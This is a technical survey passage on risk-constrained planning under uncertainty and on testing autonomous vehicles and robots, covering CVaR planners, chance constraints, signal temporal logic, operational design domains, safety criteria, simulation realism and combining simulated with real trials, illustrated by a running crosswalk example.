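Bounded-parameter MDPs (Givan, Leach and Dean, 2000) give each probability an interval instead of a single value. The planner picks the worst-case probabilities separately for each state and action, so the resulting model may combine faults that could never occur together, making the plan more cautious than necessary. Robust POMDPs also allow for errors in the sensor model. Galesloot and colleagues' 2025 method alternates between finding a worst-case model for the current policy and computing a new policy for that model.

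Suppose the detection rate at the crosswalk could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.8. In the worst case, the look-twice plan has an expected cost of 9.95, which is still narrowly better than stopping. If the rate could be as low as 0.5, the worst case rises to 28.5 and a robust planner stops at once. A planner using the narrower interval also assumes that the two readings are independent. If the truck blocks both, the true expected cost is 23.1, well above the planner's worst case of 9.95.

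### Time inconsistency and nested measures

In a sequence of decisions, the plan that is best under a risk measure at the start can stop being the best one later, even if nothing unforeseen has happened. Suppose a delivery robot finds its corridor blocked on one trip in ten. It can then take a detour, with a penalty of 10, or squeeze past, with no penalty nine times in ten and a penalty of 50 one time in ten. The robot minimises CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes.

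Before the trip, a plan to squeeze past has a 1% chance of costing 50. The worst 10% of trips then cost 5 on average, against 10 with the detour, so the robot plans to squeeze past. Once the corridor is blocked, the worst 10% of the remaining outcomes cost 50 if it squeezes past and 10 if it takes the detour, so it switches to the detour. This reversal makes CVaR time-inconsistent. Majumdar and Pavone give an example of the opposite, in which a plan is unacceptable under CVaR at the start but acceptable in every situation that can follow.

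The repair is to apply a one-step measure ρₖ at each step and nest the results, where Zₖ is the cost at step k and N is the last step:

ρ(Zₖ, …, Z_N) = Zₖ + ρₖ( Zₖ₊₁ + ρₖ₊₁( Zₖ₊₂ + … + ρ_N₋₁(Z_N) … ))

Planning backwards, the robot now calculates that squeezing past will have a CVaR of 50 once the corridor is blocked, so it plans the detour from the start. But nested values are harder to interpret. From the start, the nested value of squeezing past is 50, which is the average over the worst tenth of the worst tenth, or 1% of trips. With ten uncertain steps, any regulator would find it hard to say what the value means. Majumdar and Pavone still recommend nested measures for sequential decisions, and leave open whether this conflict with interpretability can be avoided.

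Constraints cause a similar problem. In an example from Ho and colleagues, a rover must choose between two cave tunnels while keeping its expected wheel damage below 5. Tunnel A offers more reward, but any rocks there would cause damage of 10. If an observation raises the probability of rocks in A to 0.8, the expected damage there rises to 8. Under the optimal policy the rover still enters A, because the expected damage averaged over all possible observations is within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and show that it affects fixed policies as well as randomised ones. If the rover replans after the observation, it takes the other tunnel, but it may earn less reward than if it had planned for that tunnel from the start.

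Their remedy is to impose the limit again after every possible history, counting the expected cost already incurred. They prove that if some policy meets these limits, there is an optimal policy that doesn't randomize. At the crosswalk, a limit of 0.1% applied this way forbids driving on at a belief of 0.0049, so the car stops at once. A car that left this rule out of its planning, took two readings and only then checked the limit would also stop, but at a cost of 12 instead of 10.

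### A chance-constrained planner step by step

Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) introduced RAO\*, a planner that searches forward from the starting belief and prunes any branch whose risk is certain to exceed the limit. It finds an optimal fixed policy if it runs to completion. But according to *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018), the true risk can be much larger than the algorithm indicates if the search stops early. This is a serious drawback for a planner that has only a fraction of a second per decision.

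Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, extend BetaZero for larger problems. They add a third network output, which estimates the probability of failure from a given belief. To train it, they run the planner in simulation and label each step by whether the run failed from then on. In operation, each simulation in the tree search works as follows:

1. Among the actions whose estimated failure probability F(b, a) is within the current threshold, choose the one with the highest sum of estimated value and exploration bonus.
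2. Sample the next belief, the reward and the probability p of failing at this step from the model.
3. On reaching a new belief, take its value and its future failure probability p′ from the network.
4. Combine the probabilities as p + δ(1 − p)p′, where δ discounts later failures, and update the averages along the path.
5. Adjust the threshold at each belief on the path. If F(b, a) is above it, raise it by η(1 − Δ₀), and otherwise lower it by ηΔ₀, where Δ₀ is the target and η a small step size. Keep it between the lowest and highest F of the actions tried, so that at least one action remains available.

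The risk threshold for choosing an action can rise above Δ₀ but never falls below it. If every action looks too risky, the search raises the threshold instead of halting, so Δ₀ is a target and not a hard limit. Step 4 also treats failing now and failing later as independent, and a δ below 1 understates later failures.

Moss and colleagues tested the planner on the LightDark localisation task, a simplified aircraft collision avoidance problem and the underground storage of carbon dioxide, with 100 runs each:

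| Task | Target failure rate | Failure rate | Return | Failure rate, fixed threshold | Return, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 0.01 | 0.01 | 13.07 | 0.66 | 27.47 |
| Collision avoidance | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.74 | 0.03 | −1.00 |
| Carbon storage | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.62 | 0.69 | 6.18 |

Surprisingly, a fixed threshold led to more failures. One likely reason is that the search often found no action within the limit, which left it with nothing to guide its choice. On LightDark, the planner achieved a better trade-off between return and safety than BetaZero did with any penalty tried, from 10 to 1000. However, 100 runs are too few to confirm the targets, because one failure in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

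### Planners from 2025 and 2026

Recent planners bring CVaR into tree search. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), Zhang and colleagues (2025) put a CVaR constraint on the total cost and adjust the weight of that constraint during the search. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, use the nested form instead. They replace the average over future beliefs in the Bellman equation with a CVaR:

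Q(b, a) = c(b, a) + γ CVaR_α[ V(b′) ]

This lowered the tail risk in their benchmarks. Their bound on the sampling error grows by a factor of roughly 1/α with each further step of lookahead, so small tails and long horizons require very many samples.

The immediate cost c(b, a) in this formula is still an average over the belief. At the last decision at the crosswalk, this cost is 4.9 for driving on, so the planner would drive on whatever the value of α. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) instead applies CVaR to the immediate cost at each step and keeps the ordinary expected sum over time. With a 1% tail, the cost of driving on becomes 490, and the car stops. Any planner based on expected cost can adopt this method by changing only its cost calculation.

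Other work handles safety outside the search. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, use separate controllers for reaching the goal, gathering information and staying safe. In a version of LightDark where the best readings are at the edge of a forbidden zone, their system reached the goal safely in 99 of 100 runs, compared with 56 for the best constrained tree search. The comparison somewhat favours their system, because the tree searches limit expected cost and not the probability of failure. Shortening the time step of one tree search from 1 second to 0.1 seconds raised the number of runs that avoided the zone from 35 to 79, but lowered the number that reached the goal from 90 to 66.

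A planner that checks its constraint only at each time step can also violate it between steps. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026) reports that for such planners, the share of chance constraints satisfied between steps fell to zero in the most confined environment. Testers should check trajectories at a finer time step than the planner uses.

### What the planner's risk figure is worth

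A tester needs to know what period a stated risk covers. The system of Vahs and colleagues is guaranteed to stay safe with 99% probability during each interval between sensor readings. At five readings a second, the guarantee over ten seconds is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, although the observed safety rate was much higher.

The figure is also an estimate. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) prove in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* that if the CVaR of the safety violation over the worst α of outcomes is at most zero, the probability of a violation is at most α. They tested a controller based on this result on a simulated robot arm inserting a box into a shelf slot whose position was uncertain. With α set to 50%, the controller's estimate met the constraint and the box still struck its surroundings in 27% of trials, which is within the 50% the theorem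 allows. With α set to 5%, the box did not strike its surroundings in any of the 11 trials, and the success rate rose from 55% to 82%. But the controller used only 16 samples of the slot's position, so its estimate of the worst 5% came from a single sample.

Enwerem and colleagues did not test what happens when the planner's model differs from the simulator. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) addresses that case and aims to provide a guarantee for a robot whose true dynamics are unknown. The guarantee holds on average over planning problems drawn from one distribution, so it does not cover each problem separately or problems from outside that distribution.

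In the planner's own model, the randomised policy hits a pedestrian in exactly 0.1% of approaches to the crosswalk, which is its limit. If the truck blocks both readings, the randomised policy hits a pedestrian in 0.5% of approaches, five times the limit, and the look-twice plan does so in 2%. The planner would still calculate 0.1% for the randomised policy, so its figure is not evidence of safety and needs to be tested with a disturbance model that does not come from the planner.

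## Writing down what counts as failure, and how rare it must be

A tester who does not rely on the planner's own risk figure also needs a definition of failure that does not come from the planner. The reward is a poor definition, even though it already scores every run, because it puts safety and convenience on one scale. In the crosswalk example, the reward subtracts 1000 for a collision and 10 for a stop, so a policy that hits one pedestrian but avoids 101 stops gets a better total than one that makes those stops and hits no one.

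Some published rewards have worse faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined rewards from research in which cars learn to drive by trial and error. Of the nine rewards for which they could compare a trip that crashes halfway with a car that stays parked, seven scored the crash higher. They also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward favored staying parked. All nine allowed crashes at least as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the US, though one came from a racing game. Other faults show up only when a policy exploits them. In a common example from outside driving, an agent moves in circles to collect the same reward for progress repeatedly.

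Benchmark scores have similar gaps. The main score of NAVSIM, an open-loop driving benchmark, gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 pairs of paths that differed only in direction. The wrong-way paths ran an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, but the score, which goes from 0 to 1, changed by about 0.00002. When developers trained one planner, ReCogDrive, to maximise this score, its score rose from 0.863 to 0.905 while its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both measures. Testers therefore have to measure direction separately to find out whether optimising the score has made the driving worse.

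The tester therefore needs a separate specification, and should settle it before seeing the results. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the policy behaved as they wanted. Adjusting the specification in the same way would make it useless as a test.

### Signal temporal logic

"Keep clear of other aircraft" leaves open how far and for how long. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements. Its simplest formulas compare a measured quantity with a number, such as d > 2. Engineers combine these with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and with three operators for time:

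| Operator | Formula | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Always | □ φ | φ holds at every moment from now on |
| Eventually | ◇ φ | φ holds at some moment from now on |
| Until | φ₁ U φ₂ | φ₂ becomes true at some moment, and φ₁ holds until then |

A subscript restricts an operator to a time interval. Corso and colleagues translate two plain requirements. The first is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time, an event called a near mid-air collision:

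□ ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100)

The other is that a vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds:

◇₍₀,₁₀₀₎ (d_goal < 10)

Without the time limit, no finite test could show a violation, because the vehicle might still arrive later. Most systems need both kinds of requirement. A parked car will rarely break a separation rule, but it won't reach its goal either, while a reckless car may arrive on time after driving too close to others.

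"Until" suits a rule about waiting, such as (speed = 0) U (crosswalk clear). A car that moves before the crosswalk clears violates this formula, but so does a car that correctly waits at a crosswalk that never clears. Such details are easy to miss, and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) mentions user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret STL. Engineers should therefore test each formula on a few runs that they already know should pass or fail.

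According to Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, most industrial specifications pair a trigger with a required response. The earlier rule that a car must start braking within half a second of any alarm has this form:

□ (alarm → ◇₍₀,₀.₅₎ braking)

That rule was too weak because it covered only pedestrians who set off an alarm. A rule can also be too strict. According to slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America, "never crash" needs an "unless" clause, since another driver can hit a car that is driving correctly.

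### Robustness

An STL formula is either true or false for a given trajectory. Robustness, written ρ, measures by how much the trajectory satisfies or violates it. The calculation follows the structure of the formula:

- For a comparison d > c, take the margin d − c.
- For "not", change the sign.
- For "and", take the smaller of the two values, and for "or" the larger.
- For "always", take the smallest value over time, and for "eventually" the largest.

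Suppose the distance to a pedestrian must always exceed 2 metres, and the readings are 8, 5, 2.4 and 3. The margins are 6, 3, 0.4 and 1, so the robustness is the smallest of these, 0.4. If the third reading had been 1.5, the robustness would have been −0.5. A trajectory satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative.

For the aircraft rule, the calculation gives

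ρ = min over t of max(d_h − 500, d_v − 100)

When the aircraft are 300 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet vertically, the two margins are −200 and 50. Either kind of separation is enough, so the value at that moment is the larger margin, 50.

Robustness lets engineers search for failures systematically. Runs with a robustness of 0.4 and 6 both pass, but small changes to the first are more likely to produce a failure. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) also uses the "critical time point", the moment that determines the robustness value. In the pedestrian example, this is the third reading, so an engineer would look there first.

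Robustness also has the weakness of depending on a single moment. A car that stays 2.4 metres from the pedestrian at all four readings has a robustness of 0.4 too, although it spends longer close to the limit. Speed doesn't affect the score either, unless the formula includes it. Halder and colleagues propose a measure that combines violations in space and time.

The choice of units can also determine whether a search finds a failure, even though it never changes whether the rule is broken. Zhang and colleagues consider the rule that a car's speed must exceed 20 km/h whenever its engine runs above 4000 revolutions per minute (rpm). At each moment, the robustness is the larger of 4000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3900 rpm and 25 km/h, the margins are 100 and 5, so the robustness is 100. If the speed drops to 15 km/h, the robustness is still 100, and a search can't detect from it that the car is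 closer to a failure. With engine speed in thousands of rpm, the same drop would lower the robustness from 5 to 0.1.

*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) suggests dividing each quantity by its known operating range. Corso and colleagues note that this range may not be known in advance. Zhang and colleagues instead keep the margins separate and let an algorithm learn which one to work on next.

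The minimum and maximum also have sharp corners, which hinder optimisation methods that follow a gradient. Smoothed versions replace the minimum of m margins a₁, …, aₘ with

−(1/k) ln( e^(−k a₁) + … + e^(−k aₘ) )

*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) shows that this value is never above the true minimum and at most ln(m)/k below it. For the margins 6, 3, 0.4 and 1, the value is 0.3998 with k = 10. With k = 1 it is −0.09, so a safe run looks like a failure.

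The corresponding formula for the maximum errs in the opposite direction. If a vehicle misses its goal by 0.5 metres at each of three readings, the true robustness is −0.5, but the smoothed value with k = 1 is 0.6, so the run wrongly appears to succeed. Gilpin and colleagues use a weighted average that never exceeds the true maximum. With their version, a positive value guarantees that the run satisfies the specification, but a negative value may be a false alarm. Testers can search with a smoothed measure, but they should check each failure it finds against the exact formula.

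### The operational design domain

A failure rate means little without the conditions it applies to. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. The full claim is that the probability of violating the specification within the ODD is at most some limit.

The look-twice plan has a collision rate of 0.4% on a street where a pedestrian is present in one approach in ten. On a street beside a school, where a pedestrian is present in three approaches in ten, the rate would be 1.2%. A claim about the first street therefore does not cover the school street, even with the same car and specification.

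To test a whole operational design domain (ODD), engineers can divide it into situations. In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) give the example of a ship whose ODD has three attributes. Two are the densities of two types of vessel, each none, low or high, and the third is the shortest time to collision, either short or long. Together they give 18 situations. In a small simulation study, the researchers introduced disturbances from outside the ODD. A fixed controller broke its requirements in all 20 variants, even though the requirements allowed a near collision with a probability of almost 0.95 over 50 situations. Their adaptation method prevented the violations in 14 of the variants.

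A developer can make the claim easier to support by narrowing the ODD, for example to dry roads in daylight. The system then has to detect when it is leaving those conditions, which may be difficult, and the tests should include the approach to each boundary.

### How rare is rare enough?

One way to set the limit is as an absolute figure. Under certification guidance for large airliners, for instance, catastrophic failures should be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. The figure is the same for every manufacturer, and engineers can divide it among a system's parts. But someone has to justify the number, and the unit matters. A limit of one failure per million hours allows one per 20 million kilometres for a car travelling at 20 km/h and one per 100 million for a car at 100 km/h, so it is five times as strict per kilometre for the faster car.

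Confirming that a system's failure rate is below a very low limit also takes an enormous number of tests. The draft safety principles in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contain no numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small to provide statistically significant evidence.

The draft instead uses the standard of a careful and competent human driver. This is easy to understand and stricter than a standard based on the average driver, which would include people who are drunk or distracted. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, including objections to this standard. Some respondents pointed out that "careful and competent" has no fixed definition, even in case law. Others thought the standard too low, because the public expects more of machines. Data on human drivers also rarely match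 a vehicle's ODD. A car that drives only in good weather should have fewer crashes than people who drive in all weathers, even if it drives no better.

Another approach is to require that the new system be no worse than the one it replaces. Testers can run both through the same simulated situations, so some errors in the simulator affect both results alike. Aircraft engineers use a related comparison, the risk ratio, which divides the probability of a near mid-air collision with an avoidance system by the probability without it. However, if the old system performs poorly, the new one can be no worse and still perform poorly. It is also not always clear what the new system replaces. A driverless taxi might replace trips in human-driven cars or trips by bus, and buses have a much better safety record.

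British health and safety law instead requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking a further precaution unless its burden is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. At the crosswalk, stopping every time instead of looking twice adds about 1,570 in other penalties for each collision it prevents, so a planner with a collision penalty of 1000 looks twice. But 1.57 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate, so under this test the car should probably stop.

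This test is useful because it requires developers to keep reducing risk even after they have met a numerical limit. But it has no fixed pass mark, because the result depends on the value assigned to a life, which precautions the developer considered and what counts as "grossly". It works better alongside an upper limit on risk that no cost can justify exceeding.

With any of these criteria, an average can hide harm to one group. Suppose a new sensor misses most pedestrians only 10% of the time, but misses wheelchair users 50% of the time, and one pedestrian in twenty uses a wheelchair. The old sensor missed everyone 20% of the time. With two independent readings, the share of pedestrians hit under the look-twice plan changes as follows:

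| Group | Old sensor | New sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 4% | 25% |
| Other pedestrians | 4% | 1% |
| All pedestrians | 4% | 2.2% |

The overall rate falls by almost half, while the rate for wheelchair users rises more than sixfold. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned in its response to the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences. The UK draft accordingly includes an aim to avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. An overall rate can also hide differences between scenarios, since a car could do very well on motorways and badly at crosswalks. The natural remedy is to set a separate limit for each group and scenario, but each limit needs its own evidence, and small groups appear in few tests.

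### Rules that resist formalisation

Traffic law is an obvious source of specifications, and researchers have translated parts of it into logic. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys this work, including temporal-logic versions of German motorway rules and of intersection right-of-way rules, as well as computer-checked proofs about safe following distance. Translating a whole traffic code is laborious, so most projects cover only a part. Newer work tries to make the process more systematic. *MakSafe* (2026) presents a framework for specifying and checking road safety rules, and *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) describes a method for turning traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language.

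The law often leaves out numbers that a formula needs. For example, a rule may require a driver to keep a sufficient distance from the car ahead. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second and can brake equally hard, the required gap is the distance the second car covers before it starts to brake. A reaction time of 1 second gives a gap of 20 metres. According to one response to DfT, courts consider 1.6 seconds reasonable for a human driver, which gives a gap of 32 metres. An engineer who picks one of these values is interpreting the law, so lawyers should review the choice.

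Rules can also conflict. When a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, a car must either cross the lane boundary or stay behind the vehicle. Halder and colleagues rank the rules and choose the path that best satisfies the most important ones. In their example, the best path passes the obstacle and returns to the lane. Another path gets further but never returns, so it ranks lower, and a path with a collision ranks last. Testers need a similar ranking, or they will count all sensible overtaking as failure.

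A police officer's gestures are harder still. The formula itself is easy to write:

□ (officer signals stop → ◇₍₀,₅₎ speed = 0)

It is hard to decide when "officer signals stop" is true. Gestures vary, a construction worker may make similar ones, and an officer can wave a car through a red light, which overrides the rule to stop there. If the tester relies on the car's own perception software to decide, the car will pass the test whenever it fails to notice the officer. The tester has to use another source, such as people who label recordings or a simulator in which the officer's actions are known.

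## Building and checking the simulated environment

A simulator gives the tester the true state of the scene, but every result depends on how closely the simulation matches the real world. A test environment has four parts. A dynamics model computes how things move, such as how far a car slides on a wet road. A sensor model turns the true state into readings. Behaviour models control the other road users, and a disturbance model gives the probability of everything random.

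*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sensor-level and object-level simulators. Sensor-level simulators render camera, lidar or radar output, so they can test the whole system, but they need a lot of computing power. Object-level simulators update positions and speeds directly, so they are fast but can't test perception. The crosswalk example is object-level, with fixed detection and false alarm rates in place of the camera and its software. If the simulator passed the pedestrian's true position straight to the planner, the car would never hit anyone.

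### Where the probabilities come from

Engineers can fit the disturbance model to records, as aviation researchers do with radar tracks of aircraft encounters. The amount of data limits the accuracy of the fit. If 20 of 200 recorded approaches had a pedestrian behind the truck, the best estimate is 10%, but the true probability could easily be from 7% to 15%. The collision rate of the look-twice plan would then be from about 0.3% to 0.6%.

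For a new sensor or rare weather, there may be no records, so experts have to estimate the numbers. Suppose they agree only that the detection rate is between 0.7 and 0.9. The tester should run the simulation at both values, because the collision rate is 0.9% at a detection rate of 0.7 but 0.1% at 0.9. If the aim is to find failures rather than estimate how often they occur, engineers may also set the noise higher than they expect it to be.

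Disturbances can also depend on the situation, so Corso and colleagues write the disturbance model as p(x | s), the probability of disturbance x in state s. For example, a missed detection is more likely when the truck hides the pedestrian. The simulator can represent this only if its state records whether the pedestrian is hidden.

### Why replay fails

Replaying recorded traffic avoids modelling other people's behaviour, since they repeat what they did in the recording. This works only while the tested car stays close to where the original car was at each moment. If it drives 1 metre per second slower, it is 5 metres behind after five seconds, and a recorded pedestrian who crossed behind the original car now walks into its side. A recorded driver following it will not brake for it. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page gives this inability to respond as the reason simulation needs reactive agents.

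The errors can also go in the other direction. A recorded pedestrian who waited because the original driver looked determined will also wait for a hesitant car, so the test omits the confusion that the hesitation would cause on a real street.

Reconstruction simulators render a recorded scene from new viewpoints, so the camera images stay correct when the car leaves the recorded path. But as *WorldOcc* (2026) points out, they don't provide a learnable model of how other road users behave.

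### Traffic that reacts

The usual reactive traffic in driving research follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for a driver's acceleration:

dv/dt = a [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)² ]

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the desired speed, a the maximum acceleration, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* the gap the driver wants. For example, a driver travelling at 10 m/s wants a speed of 15 m/s and a gap of 15 metres, with a = 1.5 m/s² and δ = 4. If the car ahead is 30 metres away, the driver accelerates at 0.8 m/s². If another car starts to move into the driver's lane 10 metres ahead, the formula does not account for it until it enters the lane. The gap then drops from 30 metres to 10, and the driver brakes at 2.2 m/s².

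Real drivers anticipate a lane change and either make room or close the gap. A planner can exploit traffic simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) by pushing in, because the car behind always gives way eventually. *nuPlan-R* (2025) also reports that IDM agents react late in complex traffic, which makes them collide with the tested car more often.

Hagedorn and colleagues replaced IDM, a rule-based traffic model, with SMART, a neural network trained on recorded traffic to predict each road user's next half-second of movement. They retested 14 planners, and nearly all the overall scores fell, so the rule-based traffic had made the planners look better than they were. Yet many planners improved in lane changes and turns, where SMART's simulated drivers cooperated more. In the hardest scenarios, the learned planners failed abruptly, while the rule-based planners maintained reasonable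 basic behaviour.

Some learned traffic models let the tester choose a driving style, so aggressive driving can be one of the disturbances the tester varies. The tester needs to check that the control produces the intended style. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, trained agents that they could steer towards safer or slower driving. An early version seemed to respond very strongly to the speed control, but 76% of its agents had stalled.

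### How researchers score realism

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) is a widely used benchmark for simulated traffic. A traffic model receives one second of recorded traffic and a map, and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Only one real continuation exists, so the score measures how probable that continuation is according to the 32 simulated ones. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, give a formula equivalent to

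score = Σ_d w_d · exp( average of ln P_d(recorded value) )

Each d is a feature, such as speed, distance to the nearest object or whether the road user is off the road, and w_d is its weight. P_d is the share of a road user's simulated values that fall in the same histogram bin as the recorded value, and the average covers all road users and moments. For example, if a quarter of a car's simulated speeds fall in the same bin as its recorded speed at some moment, P_d for speed is 0.25 at that moment. Even 32 exact copies of the recording score below 1, because the histogram pools values from all moments and a car that changes speed fills several bins.

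Lu and colleagues list results on the 2025 version of the benchmark, including their own model, CNeVA:

| Traffic model | Motion | Interaction | Map | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a constant velocity | 0.225 | 0.433 | 0.454 | 0.399 |
| CNeVA | 0.473 | 0.748 | 0.809 | 0.715 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.494 | 0.811 | 0.919 | 0.786 |
| The recording itself | 0.557 | 0.858 | 0.959 | 0.833 |

SMART-R1 covers 89% of the distance from constant velocity to the recording. Ahmadi and colleagues report 0.7867 for their own model and 0.7861 for the runner-up, with the traffic-light component set to its maximum for every model. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, a rule-based simulator, on the 2024 version. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

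The top scores are too close together to separate the models clearly, and Ahmadi and colleagues suspect that the metric is part of the reason. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse shows that the metric can give a low score to error-free human driving. Collisions and off-road events make up half the score. In a sample of 5,000 recorded scenarios, 4.2% of the trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road, almost certainly because of labelling errors. When Cornelisse removed these events from the recorded trajectories, the result still matched the human driving exactly but scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

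A high realism score is therefore weak evidence that the simulated traffic is safe to test against. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the traffic model with the highest score, 0.755, had a worse collision rate than the alternatives. If simulated drivers crash too often, the tester will spend time on failures that no real car would face. Counting collisions among the simulated road users is a simple extra check, and *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) includes it among its metrics.

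The score also compares simulated traffic with what people did around the car that made the recording. It does not test how they would have reacted to a car that drove differently, and a closed-loop test depends on those reactions.

### World models

A world model is a neural network that predicts what the cameras will show after each action. The policy chooses an action based on the generated images, the network generates the next images, and the cycle repeats. Engineers don't have to build each scene by hand, which is useful for robots that handle many kinds of objects.

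Developers check these simulators by testing the same policies in the real world. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, used more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks with a two-armed robot. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) combined a video model with a second model that judges task progress. Its results had a correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with real evaluations.

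These figures are impressive for choosing between policies, but a safety claim needs accurate success rates, and a correlation doesn't show whether the simulated rates are accurate. If three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated trials and in 60%, 50% and 40% of real ones, the correlation is exactly 1, yet every simulated rate is 30 percentage points too high.

In driving, some systems generate only part of the world. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes OmniDreams, which generates the sensor images inside AlpaSim, a conventional simulator that handles traffic and physics. The tester can therefore read the true positions from the simulator instead of inferring them from generated video.

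### A wrong sensor model at the crosswalk

The look-twice plan has a collision rate of 0.4% if its two readings are independent, but 2% if the truck blocks both.

If the simulator draws each reading independently, a million simulated approaches will contain about 4,000 collisions, giving a 95% confidence interval of 0.39% to 0.41% for the collision rate. More runs will narrow the interval around the wrong rate. If the team responds by adding a third reading, the simulated rate will fall to 0.08%, while the real rate stays at 2%.

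Checking the sensor one reading at a time won't reveal the mistake. In the table below, the truck hides some of the pedestrians from both readings, and the sensor detects the others at whatever rate keeps the overall miss rate at 20%:

| Pedestrians hidden from both readings | Detection rate for the others | One reading misses | Both readings miss | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
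| 10% | 89% | 20% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2.0% |

A test of single readings can't distinguish the three sensors, so the tester has to count how often both readings in an approach miss. Fifty approaches with a dummy behind a parked truck are enough, because independent readings would produce about two double misses and repeated readings about ten. A simple fix is for the simulator to decide once per approach whether the truck hides the pedestrian and use that answer for both readings.

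### Combining simulated and real trials

Testers can measure the gap between simulation and reality with paired trials. They run the policy in a real situation, rebuild the same situation in the simulator, run it there and compare the results. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method, uses the differences to correct a much larger set of simulations:

estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

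The first term is the average result of N extra simulations. The second is the average difference between the real result Yᵢ and the simulated result fᵢ over n pairs.

Suppose both readings at the crosswalk miss the dummy in 20 of 100 real trials and in 4 of the 100 matching simulations, and another 10,000 simulations also give a miss rate of 4%. The estimated miss rate is 0.04 + (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.20. Multiplying this by the probability of a pedestrian, 0.1, gives the true collision rate of 2%.

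One way to get a 90% interval is to compute a 91% interval for the correction and a 99% interval for the simulated average, then add the two lower ends to get the new lower end and the two upper ends to get the new upper end. The two intervals miss their true values at most 9% and 1% of the time, so the combined interval misses at most 10% of the time. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses this split for robot tests that rebuild real scenes in simulation. With suitable intervals, the guarantee holds for any number of trials, however poor the simulator.

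A poor simulator still gives a wide interval because, with plenty of simulations, the width depends mainly on how much Y − f varies from pair to pair. In the crosswalk example, the simulated misses are independent of the real ones, so the difference has a variance of 0.16 + 0.038 = 0.198, compared with 0.16 for the real results alone. The method corrects the bias, but its interval is about 11% wider than one from the 100 real trials alone. To reduce the number of real trials needed, the simulator would have to predict which of them fail, for example by reproducing where the truck stood each time.

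Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measured how much simulation could reduce real testing of a robot arm. They evaluated how well a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects. Each object's score, from 0 to 1, was the average over five starting positions. With 60 objects tested both on the real robot and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, the 90% interval had an average width of 0.16, compared with 0.187 using the 60 real scores alone. The researchers estimated that simulation saved over 25% of the real tests needed to reach the narrower width.

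The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 in that experiment. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was just over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. In a check with up to 50,000 simulations, the best version of the method had gained nearly everything it could by 5,000.

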